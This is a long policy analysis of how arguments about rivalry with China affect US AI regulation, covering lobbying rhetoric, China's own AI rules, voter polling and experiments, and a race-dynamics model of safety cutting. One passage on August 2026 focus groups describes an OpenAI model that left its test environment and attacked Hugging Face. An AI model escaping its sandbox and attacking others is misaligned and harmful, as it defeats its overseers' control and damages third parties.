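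The argument that regulation would slow the US in its race with China has been more effective at stopping federal AI rules than at removing state ones. This is partly because a committee chair or a president can stop a federal bill alone, while Congress needs a majority in both chambers, and usually 60 votes in the Senate, to preempt state laws. Steve Scalise was House majority leader before the 2024 election and had a large say in which bills reached the floor. He said then that Republicans would not support any meaningful AI regulation because they wanted to preserve American dominance.

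### What studies of the rhetoric can show

Showing that companies talk about China is easier than showing that the talk changes policy. *When the chips are down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines the argument in speeches, advertisements, hearings, lobbying papers and government appointments. Liu's article in Transformer draws on that research and connects what people said with what they stood to gain. For example, Alexandr Wang warned Congress that China was outspending the United States on military AI while his company, Scale AI, was winning Pentagon contracts, including one worth $249 million.

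This method documents motives and repeated claims well, but it can't show how often legislators would have rejected the same rules anyway. A researcher who looks for mentions of China will also find them more readily than the other arguments lobbyists made at the same meetings. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Liu that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," but the moratorium failed even though its supporters invoked China.

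Hashim and Liu have interests too. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy that is concerned with catastrophic risks. Liu discloses this funding and reports that the foundation also funded two of the research organizations whose ideas about a race helped shape Biden's chip controls. Her account is more credible because it shows people on both sides of the regulation debate using China to get what they wanted.

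Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in an earlier paper of his own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." Cruz's argument doesn't depend on whether China is in that race, because he would want to win a contest over market share and military uses even if China had no interest in superintelligence.

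In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), Rachel Leach analyzed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She grouped passages by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses introduced and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it on behalf of American values. She calls the third "AI nationalism." William Dally of Nvidia, for instance, asked senators to weigh concerns about security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead."

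One of her examples is Rijul Gupta, who ran a company that detects faked media. He warned the senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place," presenting China as a country with too many rules and arguing that such rules would make America more like it. Cruz and Sacks also argue for lighter regulation, but their race argument assumes that China is unburdened by such rules and would benefit if America adopted them.

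Leach covers only one subcommittee, before Trump returned to office, and gives representative quotations instead of counting how often each theme appeared. The paper also gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another. More importantly, she did not test whether the testimony affected anyone's vote. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, repeated several of the industry's ideas and then sponsored one of the strictest testing bills in Congress, so a senator can evidently adopt the industry's language without adopting its position on regulation.

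Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, disputes this argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, where he calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice." He says it rests on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a lead gained by deregulating will last, that rules slow innovation substantially, and that the lead makes the country safer than the rules would have.

His evidence against a lasting lead is that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This suggests that a lead gained by deregulating may not last long. But the figures don't settle the dispute, because a supporter of the race argument can also cite them to argue that a country that is barely ahead has the most to lose from a delay.

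Abiri's evidence about how rules affect industry comes largely from outside AI. He cites a 2017 review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness, and argues that pollution standards helped create electric carmakers such as Tesla and BYD. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that regulation always hurts industry, but it is weaker evidence about frontier AI, where developers count their leads in months and a carmaker's experience over decades may not apply.

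Abiri's third point is the most persuasive. If unregulated American models help criminals attack computer networks or make biological weapons, the United States has gained its lead by creating new threats to itself. This uses the threat argument to answer the race argument, and people can accept it while still caring about competition with China. But it needs evidence that a given rule would reduce the threat, which his legal analysis can't provide.

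### China has AI rules too

American Global Strategies says that Chinese industries are "very lightly regulated," despite the state's power over them. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says this is wrong for AI. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, writes that China has had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations for four years. Its companies largely caught up with American ones in that time.

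China began regulating AI in 2021 with rules on the algorithms that recommend content, then restricted deepfakes. The most important regulation came in 2023 and covers generative AI that the public can use. A company must screen its training data, register its model with the government, and test the model before release. The test involves thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, ranging from age discrimination to inciting people to subvert the state, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be "correct." Later rules required companies to label AI-generated content, and the government has since turned its attention to psychological harm and job losses.

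None of the main proposals in Washington asks as much, in Sheehan's judgment, least of all Trump's voluntary order.

The Chinese rules did hold companies back. Some waited several months for permission to release a model, and others saw the requirements and switched from generative AI to industrial uses. The delays are also evidence against NIPP's claim that the party would make sure nobody obeyed such rules, at least when the rules protect the party's control of information. The claim could still be true of rules meant to prevent accidents that might hurt foreigners.

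Sheehan says that regulation did not cause China's progress. He credits the country's researchers, its large technology companies and their engineering resources, and he thinks policy matters much less than access to money, talent and computing power. He also notes that American companies have regained some of their advantage over the past year, as Anthropic's Mythos model showed, because they have far more capital and computing power.

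China regulated AI and still gained ground, which disproves only the claim that a country that regulates AI always falls behind. People often took Cruz to be making that claim when he said that America can't lead if it allows regulation to choke innovation. But nobody knows how fast China would have advanced without its rules. If the delays and abandoned projects set its companies back six months, they might otherwise have caught up six months sooner.

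China was also behind, and a follower can copy methods that the leader had to discover, so it might withstand a delay that would make a leader lose its position. The Chinese tests also mainly cover the content of a model's answers. A company can often pass by filtering the answers or training the model to avoid a subject, without changing what the model can do. An American test for hacking skill or loss of control could require more, because a developer whose model failed might have to rebuild its safeguards or withhold the model.

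The Chinese rules also have limited reach. They cover services that the public uses in China, so a laboratory can train and study a model before it has to satisfy the regulator. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that once a company has published a model's weights, Chinese officials cannot recall copies held abroad. Such rules burden the release of a product at home much more than the research behind it, which may be why they did so little visible damage to China's position.

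The way China wrote its rules probably helped too. The government issued narrow regulations quickly, revised them, and left many details to technical standards that companies helped to shape. Its regulators understood little about algorithms when they began meeting companies in 2022, but they learned enough from years of reviewing test results to enforce the rules faster and more reasonably. Sheehan thinks CAISI could gain similar experience by testing models with American developers. An American agency would have less freedom to improvise, since companies could sue it and Congress could cut its budget. Those limits make rules slower to change, but they also protect developers from unexplained orders like the one that took Anthropic's models offline in June.

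## Do voters support AI rules more when the argument is security or China?

American voters support AI rules by wide margins, and there is little evidence that a national security argument increases that support. Republicans usually like security proposals somewhat more than Democrats do. Reminding people of the race with China seems to reduce support for rules, though more people still choose rules than speed. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary polls, often run by groups with a stake in the answer. The few experiments mostly measured something other than support for a particular rule.

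### How much do Americans want to lead?

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 people that spring. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the importance of America leading the world in AI. The most common answer was 10, chosen by 37%, and 72% chose 6 or higher. The same share rated their concern about China becoming the leader at 6 or higher.

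The figure looked much lower a year later, when Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that only 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 called American leadership "extremely" or "very" important. Another 34% called it "somewhat" important, bringing the total to 77%, close to RAND's 72%. Pew offered respondents words instead of numbers, and a 6 out of 10, barely above the midpoint, is probably nearer to "somewhat" than to "crucial." An advocate could truthfully report either that about three-quarters of Americans consider leadership at least somewhat important or that fewer than half consider it very important.

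In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats put leadership in the top two categories. The gap between age groups was larger, with 56% of people 65 and older doing so compared with 26% of those under 30. A politician who relies on the race argument is therefore appealing mainly to older Republicans.

Pew also found that 36% of Americans think China is ahead in AI, 12% think the United States is, and a third aren't sure. This is a problem for politicians who warn that rules would squander America's lead, because few voters believe the lead exists. Someone who thinks China is already ahead might want the United States to hurry, or might think it has less to lose by being careful.

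### What do people choose when they can't have both?

In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between strict AI rules and keeping the lead over China, a tradeoff the other two surveys did not ask about. Most preferred stricter rules even if that might mean ceding the lead, as Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less supportive of regulation than other voters, but more of them favored it than opposed it.

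A poll for Napolitan News Service (2026) found a closer split. In March, Scott Rasmussen asked 1,000 registered voters which was the bigger risk, letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might allow a country like China to lead. Of those voters, 43% said limited regulation, 33% said strict rules, and 23% were unsure. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to see limited regulation as the bigger risk (48% to 42%).

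Two other polls from March 2026 support the same conclusion, but more weakly. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations whose members fear losing work to AI, found that guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the belief that America should lead China in technology (Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). But the popularity of each view doesn't show which one a person would give up if they had to choose. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) did make people choose, and 58% chose help for displaced workers while 20% chose outcompeting the world in AI. But the question said the second option might let companies profit "while eliminating jobs in the US," which few people would pick whatever they thought about China.

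Most voters seem to want America to lead in AI and also want stricter rules for it. In March 2025, Change Research found that majorities supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development. A majority also wanted stricter rules at home, even if they made American companies less competitive. These answers are consistent, because a person can want America to lead and still think a month of testing is worth the delay.

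Chong and Druckman's weighted sum, introduced at the start, helps explain why talk of China can weaken support for a rule without reversing it. Suppose a voter rates compulsory testing +3 for safety and −2 for its effect on the American lead. If she gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the lead 0.4, the total is +1.0. If a speech about China moves the weights to 0.45 and 0.55, the total falls to +0.25, so she still supports testing, but only slightly. She would oppose it if the weight on safety fell below 0.4.

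America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling effort, found a shift of this kind. Its pollsters asked people whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development or policies that allow it, raised the prospect of China becoming the world leader, and then asked again. Support for fast development rose from 19% to 33%, and support for limits fell from 66% to 50%. The design probably exaggerates the effect, because people who hear a new argument and then get the same question again can easily guess that the pollster expects them to reconsider, and no comparison group answered twice without hearing about China. Even so, a drop of 16 points is large, and more people still preferred limits than fast development.

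Voters may be more likely to choose caution over racing ahead when caution is presented as protection from specific threats than when it is presented as a general good. A June 2024 poll asked voters to choose between a "careful controlled approach" that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of voters in each party chose the careful approach, TIME reported. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, sponsored the poll, and the question included a frightening reason to be careful but no comparable reason to hurry. A fairer question would have mentioned what China might do with a lead in AI.

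### Testing for security and testing for safety

The AI Policy Institute asked about more kinds of AI rules in June 2026 than any of the other pollsters. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online panels on June 10 and 11, about a week after President Trump signed his order on frontier models. *AI Toplines* (2026) lists the institute's questions and the results by party. The institute's report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), compares eight questions about federal oversight, on which support ranged from 59% to 78%.

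The question about national security testing had the least support of the eight, with 59% in favor and 23% opposed. A bill requiring safety tests before release had much more support, with 71% in favor and 13% opposed. The table shows these two questions and four others from the same poll. For all six, respondents got an argument on each side before giving their opinion.

| Proposal | Main arguments given in favor | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
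|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must test powerful systems before release | Safety and threat | 71% | 72% | 72% |
| Developers must guard their systems against foreign governments | Threat and denial | 70% | 65% | 71% |
| Formal review of advanced models before release | Safety | 65% | 64% | 66% |
| Export controls on AI software and hardware | Denial | 64% | 61% | 72% |
| Government tests for national security risks | Threat | 59% | 56% | 65% |
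| Safety standards shared with other countries | Safety and threat | 55% | 55% | 49% |

The two testing questions describe different policies, so their results don't establish that "safety" persuades people better than "national security" does. In the 59% question, government experts test models under an arrangement with the companies, while in the 71% question the companies must do the testing themselves. Someone who distrusts federal officials could reasonably favor company testing and oppose government testing. The critics quoted in the 59% question also warned specifically about slowing "American AI development," while those in the 71% question warned about slowing innovation.

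The wording also mixes safety and security. The question about national security risks ends by asking about support for "government safety testing." The question about safety tests includes the claim that they would stop bad actors from weaponizing AI and adversaries from exploiting unsafe American technology, so its threat argument is more explicit than its label suggests.

The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. National security testing was the first question about AI on the published list, and the safety bill came twenty questions later. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they had considered bioweapons, an "off switch" and the loss of human control before they reached the safety bill, which could have made any kind of testing more appealing.

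Support for the national security tests was 9 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, but the sample had only about 350 people from each party. Allowing for the weighting, the margin of error on a gap between groups of that size is roughly 10 points, so the difference could be due to chance. It is believable, though, because Republicans were also more supportive of export controls and of cybersecurity requirements for developers. Democrats may also have been thinking of who would run the tests, since 94% of them disapproved of Trump.

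Security wording doesn't always appeal more to Republicans. Voters also chose between two goals for AI policy: keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, or giving developers freedom to innovate. The security goal won by 71% to 17%, with support from 77% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans. Because it combines the denial and race arguments, the result can't show which one people liked. Democrats may also have chosen it only because they disliked the alternative.

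A clean test would describe one rule to everyone in the same words and randomly vary only the reason given for it. No experiment of this kind appears to have been published on rules for testing frontier models. The closest substitute comes from the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that opposes preemption of state AI laws. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked Americans whether AI companies should face major financial penalties in each of five situations, which differed only in the harm. Support was 70% if an AI gave instructions to a terrorist, 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70% if it persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide. Support was lower for a serious error in a legal case (58%) and bad study help (43%).

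Voters treated the terrorist, an example from the threat argument, almost identically to the rogue system, an example from the safety argument. They seemed to care how bad the harm was, not whether it was a security matter. People who judge five situations in a row may try to be consistent, so the results could understate real differences, but they show little sign that voters support rules more when the harm involves security.

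### Export controls are popular, but no more so than testing

On June 18, the AI Policy Institute polled again, asking 1,023 likely voters about the three chip measures that later entered the Senate's defense bill. *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reported 66% support for the AI OVERWATCH Act, 63% for the MATCH Act and 60% for the Chip Security Act, with no more than 15% opposed to any of them. Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of all three, with the widest gap on the MATCH Act, which 77% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats supported. Hardly any respondents can have known the bills beforehand, so they were mostly reacting to a sentence or two of description.

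The denial argument had similar support two years earlier, when 63% of voters in the 2024 poll said exporting powerful AI models to potential adversaries like China should be illegal, including 73% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats. Many voters also accept the premise behind Representative Mast's case against selling chips to Alibaba and Tencent. In a May 2026 survey of 1,000 people by American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, 70% agreed that the Communist Party controls both China's private companies and its military, so helping one can help the other. Republicans (76%) were more likely to agree than Democrats (64%), and young people were less likely to agree than older people.

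Support for the chip bills is in the same range as support for domestic testing of AI models, so public opinion can't explain why the chip bills got further in Congress.

### What experiments have found

The best-known test of arms-race messages comes from a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019). Everyone read that the United States and China were starting an "AI arms race." A quarter of them, chosen at random, read nothing more. Another quarter also read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, with a quotation comparing China's effort to the Manhattan Project. The other two groups read that racing could cause catastrophic accidents, one with a warning from Elon Musk about World War Three and the other with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about AI's dangers and its potential for good.

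All four groups then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that worsened the arms race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant losing some American advantages.

The nationalist message had no detectable effect. Of those who read it, 48% agreed with investing more in military AI, compared with 49% of those who read no extra message. Only the message with Musk's warning made a significant difference. It reduced agreement with military investment "by 27%," according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the online version of the chapter.

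The appendix shows that the share who agreed fell from 49% to 46%, while the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 20%. When answers are scored from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement, leaving out people who said they didn't know, the average fell from about 0.62 to 0.43, a relative decline of about 31%. The 27% is presumably a relative decline in the average score too, estimated slightly differently. It is not a drop of 27 percentage points, so it does not show that a warning can turn a quarter of the public against an arms race.

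Even the small effect is doubtful. The Musk and Hawking messages had the same paragraph about accidents and differed only in the quotation, yet 50% of the Hawking group agreed with military investment. Either Musk's mention of a world war caused the whole effect, or the result was partly due to chance, which is quite possible with three messages and two questions. The nationalist message may also have failed because everyone, including the comparison group, had just read about an arms race with China. None of the questions concerned rules for AI developers at home.

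Zhang and Dafoe also found, perhaps more usefully, that support for military investment and support for cooperation were almost unrelated. The correlation was −0.05, where −1 would mean that people saw them as opposites. This is another sign that people don't automatically see a choice between competing with China and restraining AI.

*US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* reports a more recent randomized experiment. Chinese internet users who were reminded of the AI competition with the United States, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies, became more willing to give their personal data to private companies, probably because of nationalism. Critics of the race argument fear that reminders of a foreign rival might similarly make Americans more lenient toward their own technology companies. Americans might react differently, since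 many of them already dislike those companies.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 about what they want from AI rules. In a conjoint experiment, they showed each person pairs of imaginary proposals and asked which was better. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could work out how much each one affected people's choices.

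Putting safety first had the largest effect on which proposals people chose. They chose safety-first proposals roughly 56% of the time and innovation-first proposals 44%, a gap of about 12 percentage points. The preference for safety was especially strong in Britain, Germany and the United States, and it did not vary with left-right ideology.

Nobody in this study read an argument about China or national security, so its results don't show whether one would have changed their minds. But respondents preferred safety over innovation about equally strongly for proposals on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. If thinking about military uses made people more willing to trade safety for speed, that preference should have been weaker for warfare. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, whereas respondents in most of the other countries favored international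 ones.

Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, tested the arguments closest to those campaigners use. In July and August 2026 it held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show their reactions while listening to a script. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to argue that AI could cause a catastrophe. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

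In August, instead of the three executives, the firm presented an account of the OpenAI model that had left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded speculative in July now seemed plausible, including to conservatives. This fits the change among senators that autumn.

The comparison between the two rounds is informal because the groups were small and not randomly assigned, and the script changed in other ways too. It now acknowledged that the risks sounded like Hollywood and called AI "dehumanizing" instead of saying it made people "dumber." In July, participants supported the proposed rules whether or not they believed in future catastrophes. The proposals included government testing of AI systems, incident reports, a "kill switch" and stronger export controls on chips. Conservatives accepted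 specific measures like these grudgingly, but more readily than "more regulation" in general.

China came up mostly among conservatives. They worried more than liberals did that other countries would get American chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men also feared that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would restrain China. But most of those men wanted a binding international agreement rather than unrestricted American companies. Republicans in general seem less sure. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 49% of them supported shared international standards and 33% opposed them after reading that China might keep developing AI without restrictions. Another obstacle is that 74% of Americans in the New Majority Project's survey did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with a deal limiting AI.

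### Why don't legislators vote the way voters answer?

Republican voters want more regulation of AI than Republican leaders have been willing to pass. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 62% of Republicans preferred a mandatory review of advanced models, and 24% preferred a voluntary one, which Trump had just ordered. *AI Models Republican Voter Survey* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, found that 71% of 750 Republican voters wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, while 17% preferred to leave testing to the companies.

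In the same survey, people chose which of two Trump officials came closer to their own beliefs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's "We're going to make sure that things stay safe" beat David Sacks's "We've got to let the private sector cook" by 71% to 12%. The comparison was unfair to Sacks, because his line gives no reason for leaving companies alone. Toscano and Stone gave people a longer quotation from Sacks, without his name, about helping American companies win and removing red tape. It did better, with 35% agreeing and 21% disagreeing. Sixty percent agreed with an unattributed quotation from Pope Leo XIV asking AI's builders to "cultivate moral discernment", so ethical language evidently appeals to people too.

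Members of Congress divide on AI much more by party than the public does. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, told NOTUS that much of the bipartisanship of a few years earlier had "ground to a halt." Congressional aides may be less divided. A survey reported in HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* found that 57% of the aides who responded favored a combination of federal and state rules, with almost no difference between the parties. Aides do much of the drafting of bills, but unlike members, they don't face pressure from Trump or primary elections.

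Elites outside Congress don't all lean toward deregulation either. The 350 experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations were split over where AI is heading but nearly unanimous that nobody is steering it (*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing*). In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, people with high incomes, high education levels and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference than others for safety over innovation, but a stronger preference for putting governments in charge instead of companies. If legislators resemble this group, they might be more open than voters to arguments about innovation without wanting companies to regulate themselves.

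*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the only one of these studies that tested frames on legislators. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators, inviting them to a webinar on AI. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six versions of the email. Each version contained a story, expert information or just a description of the think tank, and emphasized either technological competition or ethics. One story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

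The researchers then counted who clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it. The published paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, reports that stories raised engagement by 34% compared with the plain description, and expert information raised it by 28%. The choice between competition and ethics made no difference in either party.

This is good evidence against the common assumption that politicians pay attention to AI only when someone mentions China. But a legislator who clicks on a link may not vote for a bill, and might open an email about China to find arguments against regulation. The experiment also predates ChatGPT and the current party divisions, and state legislators have less responsibility for national security than members of Congress. A similar experiment in Washington today could easily turn out differently.

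The simplest explanation for the gap between voters and legislators is that few voters choose a candidate because of AI. When Fox News asked about AI directly in May 2026, 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But when Blue Rose Research compared the importance of 39 issues, AI came 29th, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. A Republican legislator therefore risks little by ignoring a 71% majority on AI, but may risk a great deal by defying Trump or a rich industry group.

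That could change as AI becomes more important to voters, which 74% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected. Toscano and Stone tried to measure the electoral effect with a randomized experiment. They told each person that a Democratic or Republican candidate for Congress held one position on AI, then asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Supporting legal liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting limits on state AI laws hurt candidates, and in Louisiana and Michigan the effect was especially strong among Republican-leaning voters. Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are poor judges of what would change their vote. They also did not test a candidate who promised to regulate AI to protect national security.

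## Does arguing from rivalry with China make an AI race worse?

Critics of the race argument say it does harm even when it wins votes, because it encourages the United States and China to rush to build dangerous systems. This criticism combines two claims, that racing is dangerous and that talk of rivalry causes racing. There are good theoretical reasons to believe that racing is dangerous. Talk of rivalry has also helped to weaken safety proposals in the United States, as when President Trump postponed his order on frontier models. But there is little evidence that it has changed what China does. Most of the datable Chinese reactions followed American policies rather than speeches.

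### Why racing is dangerous

When a state arms itself to feel safer, its rivals feel less safe and arm themselves too, so all of them can end up in more danger even though none wanted a fight. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. It gets worse when states misjudge each other. In the late 1950s, leading American experts were convinced that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) recounts. The United States was in fact ahead, but fear of the "missile gap" helped justify a large American buildup.

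A country's AI capabilities are harder to measure than its missile arsenal. Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that tests of AI systems are imprecise and that a government may not know when a rival has hacked its systems. Two countries could go to war because each expected to win. One could also attack early because it feared that the other was about to gain a permanent lead.

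They argue that if the United States races to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), it could lose, the race could start a war, or the winner could lose control of the AI it built. Earlier arms races carried the first two risks but not the third, because missiles have no goals of their own. Racing makes loss of control more likely because it leaves less time, money and staff for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It also discourages countries from sharing what they learn.

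Researchers use the term "race dynamics" for rivals cutting safety effort because they fear falling behind. The best-known mathematical model of this is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

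A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ. The safest the leader can be without losing the race is:

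s = Δ / e (or 1, if Δ is larger than e)

The second team can overtake the leader only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so its payoff from overtaking is at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile when s − Δ > s(1 − e), or equivalently when s > Δ/e.

Suppose an American developer has a capability of 0.9, its Chinese rival has 0.7, and each thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster (e = 1). If the American developer chooses a safety level of 0.6, it scores 0.3. The Chinese developer can beat it with a safety level just under 0.4, which gives it almost a 40% chance of success where it would otherwise get nothing. The American developer therefore has to reduce its safety level to 0.2, which raises its score to 0.7. Its rival can't beat that even by taking no precautions, so the American developer wins the race, with an 80% chance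 of disaster.

The table gives the chance of disaster for other leads, and for rivals who are half as hostile.

| Lead (Δ) | Chance of disaster if e = 1 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

The pattern in these percentages is useful, although they are not forecasts. A larger lead leaves more room for safety, and so does less enmity. More enmity can therefore cancel out the benefit of a larger lead. The chance of disaster is 60% with a lead of 0.2 and moderate enmity, and it stays at 60% if both double. Chip controls are meant to increase the lead, but a campaign for them could increase enmity enough to cancel out the benefit if it persuades each country that the other's success would be a catastrophe.

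Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk of disaster when each team's capability is random. If capabilities range from 0 to μ and μ is no greater than e, the average risk with n teams is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). With μ and e both equal to 1, that is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Surprisingly, the two-team risk would fall from 67% to 50% if neither team knew its own or the other's capability, because a team that knows it is close behind has a reason to take more risks.

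The model assumes that the first powerful AI settles the contest, and that the leader understands the danger and uses any spare lead to take precautions. Both assumptions matter a great deal to the dispute over China.

### How talk could start a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the dangers of describing AI development as a race, as well as those of an actual race. They warned that competition could lead developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely, and they looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

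Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). The title refers to the claim that China is already racing the United States to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance. According to Transformer, whose article he helped to research, he considers this claim dangerous partly because people who believe it could make it come true. If American leaders said that whoever builds superintelligence first will rule the world, Chinese officials who had thought of AI mainly as a tool for industry would have a reason to start a crash program. Americans would then cite that program as proof that they had been right.

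Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying it is plausible that the leading country could at some point make its advantage permanent. He objects to what people say about China. But if a decisive lead is possible, Beijing has good reason to take American ambitions seriously. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* warns that China might try to act first if it believed the West was about to dominate it through AI. Rendall and colleagues likewise think China isn't racing now but could feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold.

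The most direct evidence that American talk of rivalry has had an effect in China is an anecdote. Samm Sacks of New America was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan's first sentence says the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The complaint is plausible, but it is one person's remark, and the plan contained actual policies as well as talk of a race.

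In the experiment described earlier, reminding Chinese internet users of the AI competition made them more willing to share personal data. This suggests that talk alone can change Chinese attitudes. But sharing data is very different from neglecting safety when developing superintelligence, and public opinion influences Chinese AI strategy only indirectly.

American talk of rivalry with China can't have created the rivalry from nothing. At most, it could change what the two countries are competing for. China's State Council announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and much of the American alarm was a response to that plan.

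Arguing from rivalry with China can start race dynamics even if China never hears the argument. If American officials drop a safety rule because they fear China, the United States is cutting safety effort regardless of what China is doing. There is better evidence for this effect than for one that depends on China hearing the argument. Both Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson cited the lead over China when they resisted restraints on AI in 2026, though either might have resisted them anyway.

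### Is China racing toward superintelligence?

China clearly wants a strong AI industry, but it is much less clear that its government is trying to build superintelligence before the United States does.

China's main national strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. In the five-year plan published in March 2026, the government says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. It has made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state AGI project would probably require. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke add that there is no sign of major investment in a Chinese Manhattan Project, and that most influential policy advisers in Beijing doubt that AGI is imminent.

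Americans have been wrong before about whether China is racing to build AGI. In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch.

Still, the evidence against a race has weaknesses. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. The lack of a government Manhattan Project for AGI in China proves little, because the United States doesn't have one either and its companies are pursuing AGI with private money. Chinese companies do spend far less. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, including the money from its initial public offering, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. But this gap may be due more to limited money and chips than to a lack of interest in AGI.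 Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for companies with fewer advanced chips and less money. If so, American export controls are part of the reason China doesn't look like a country racing to AGI, and its priorities could change if it had more chips.

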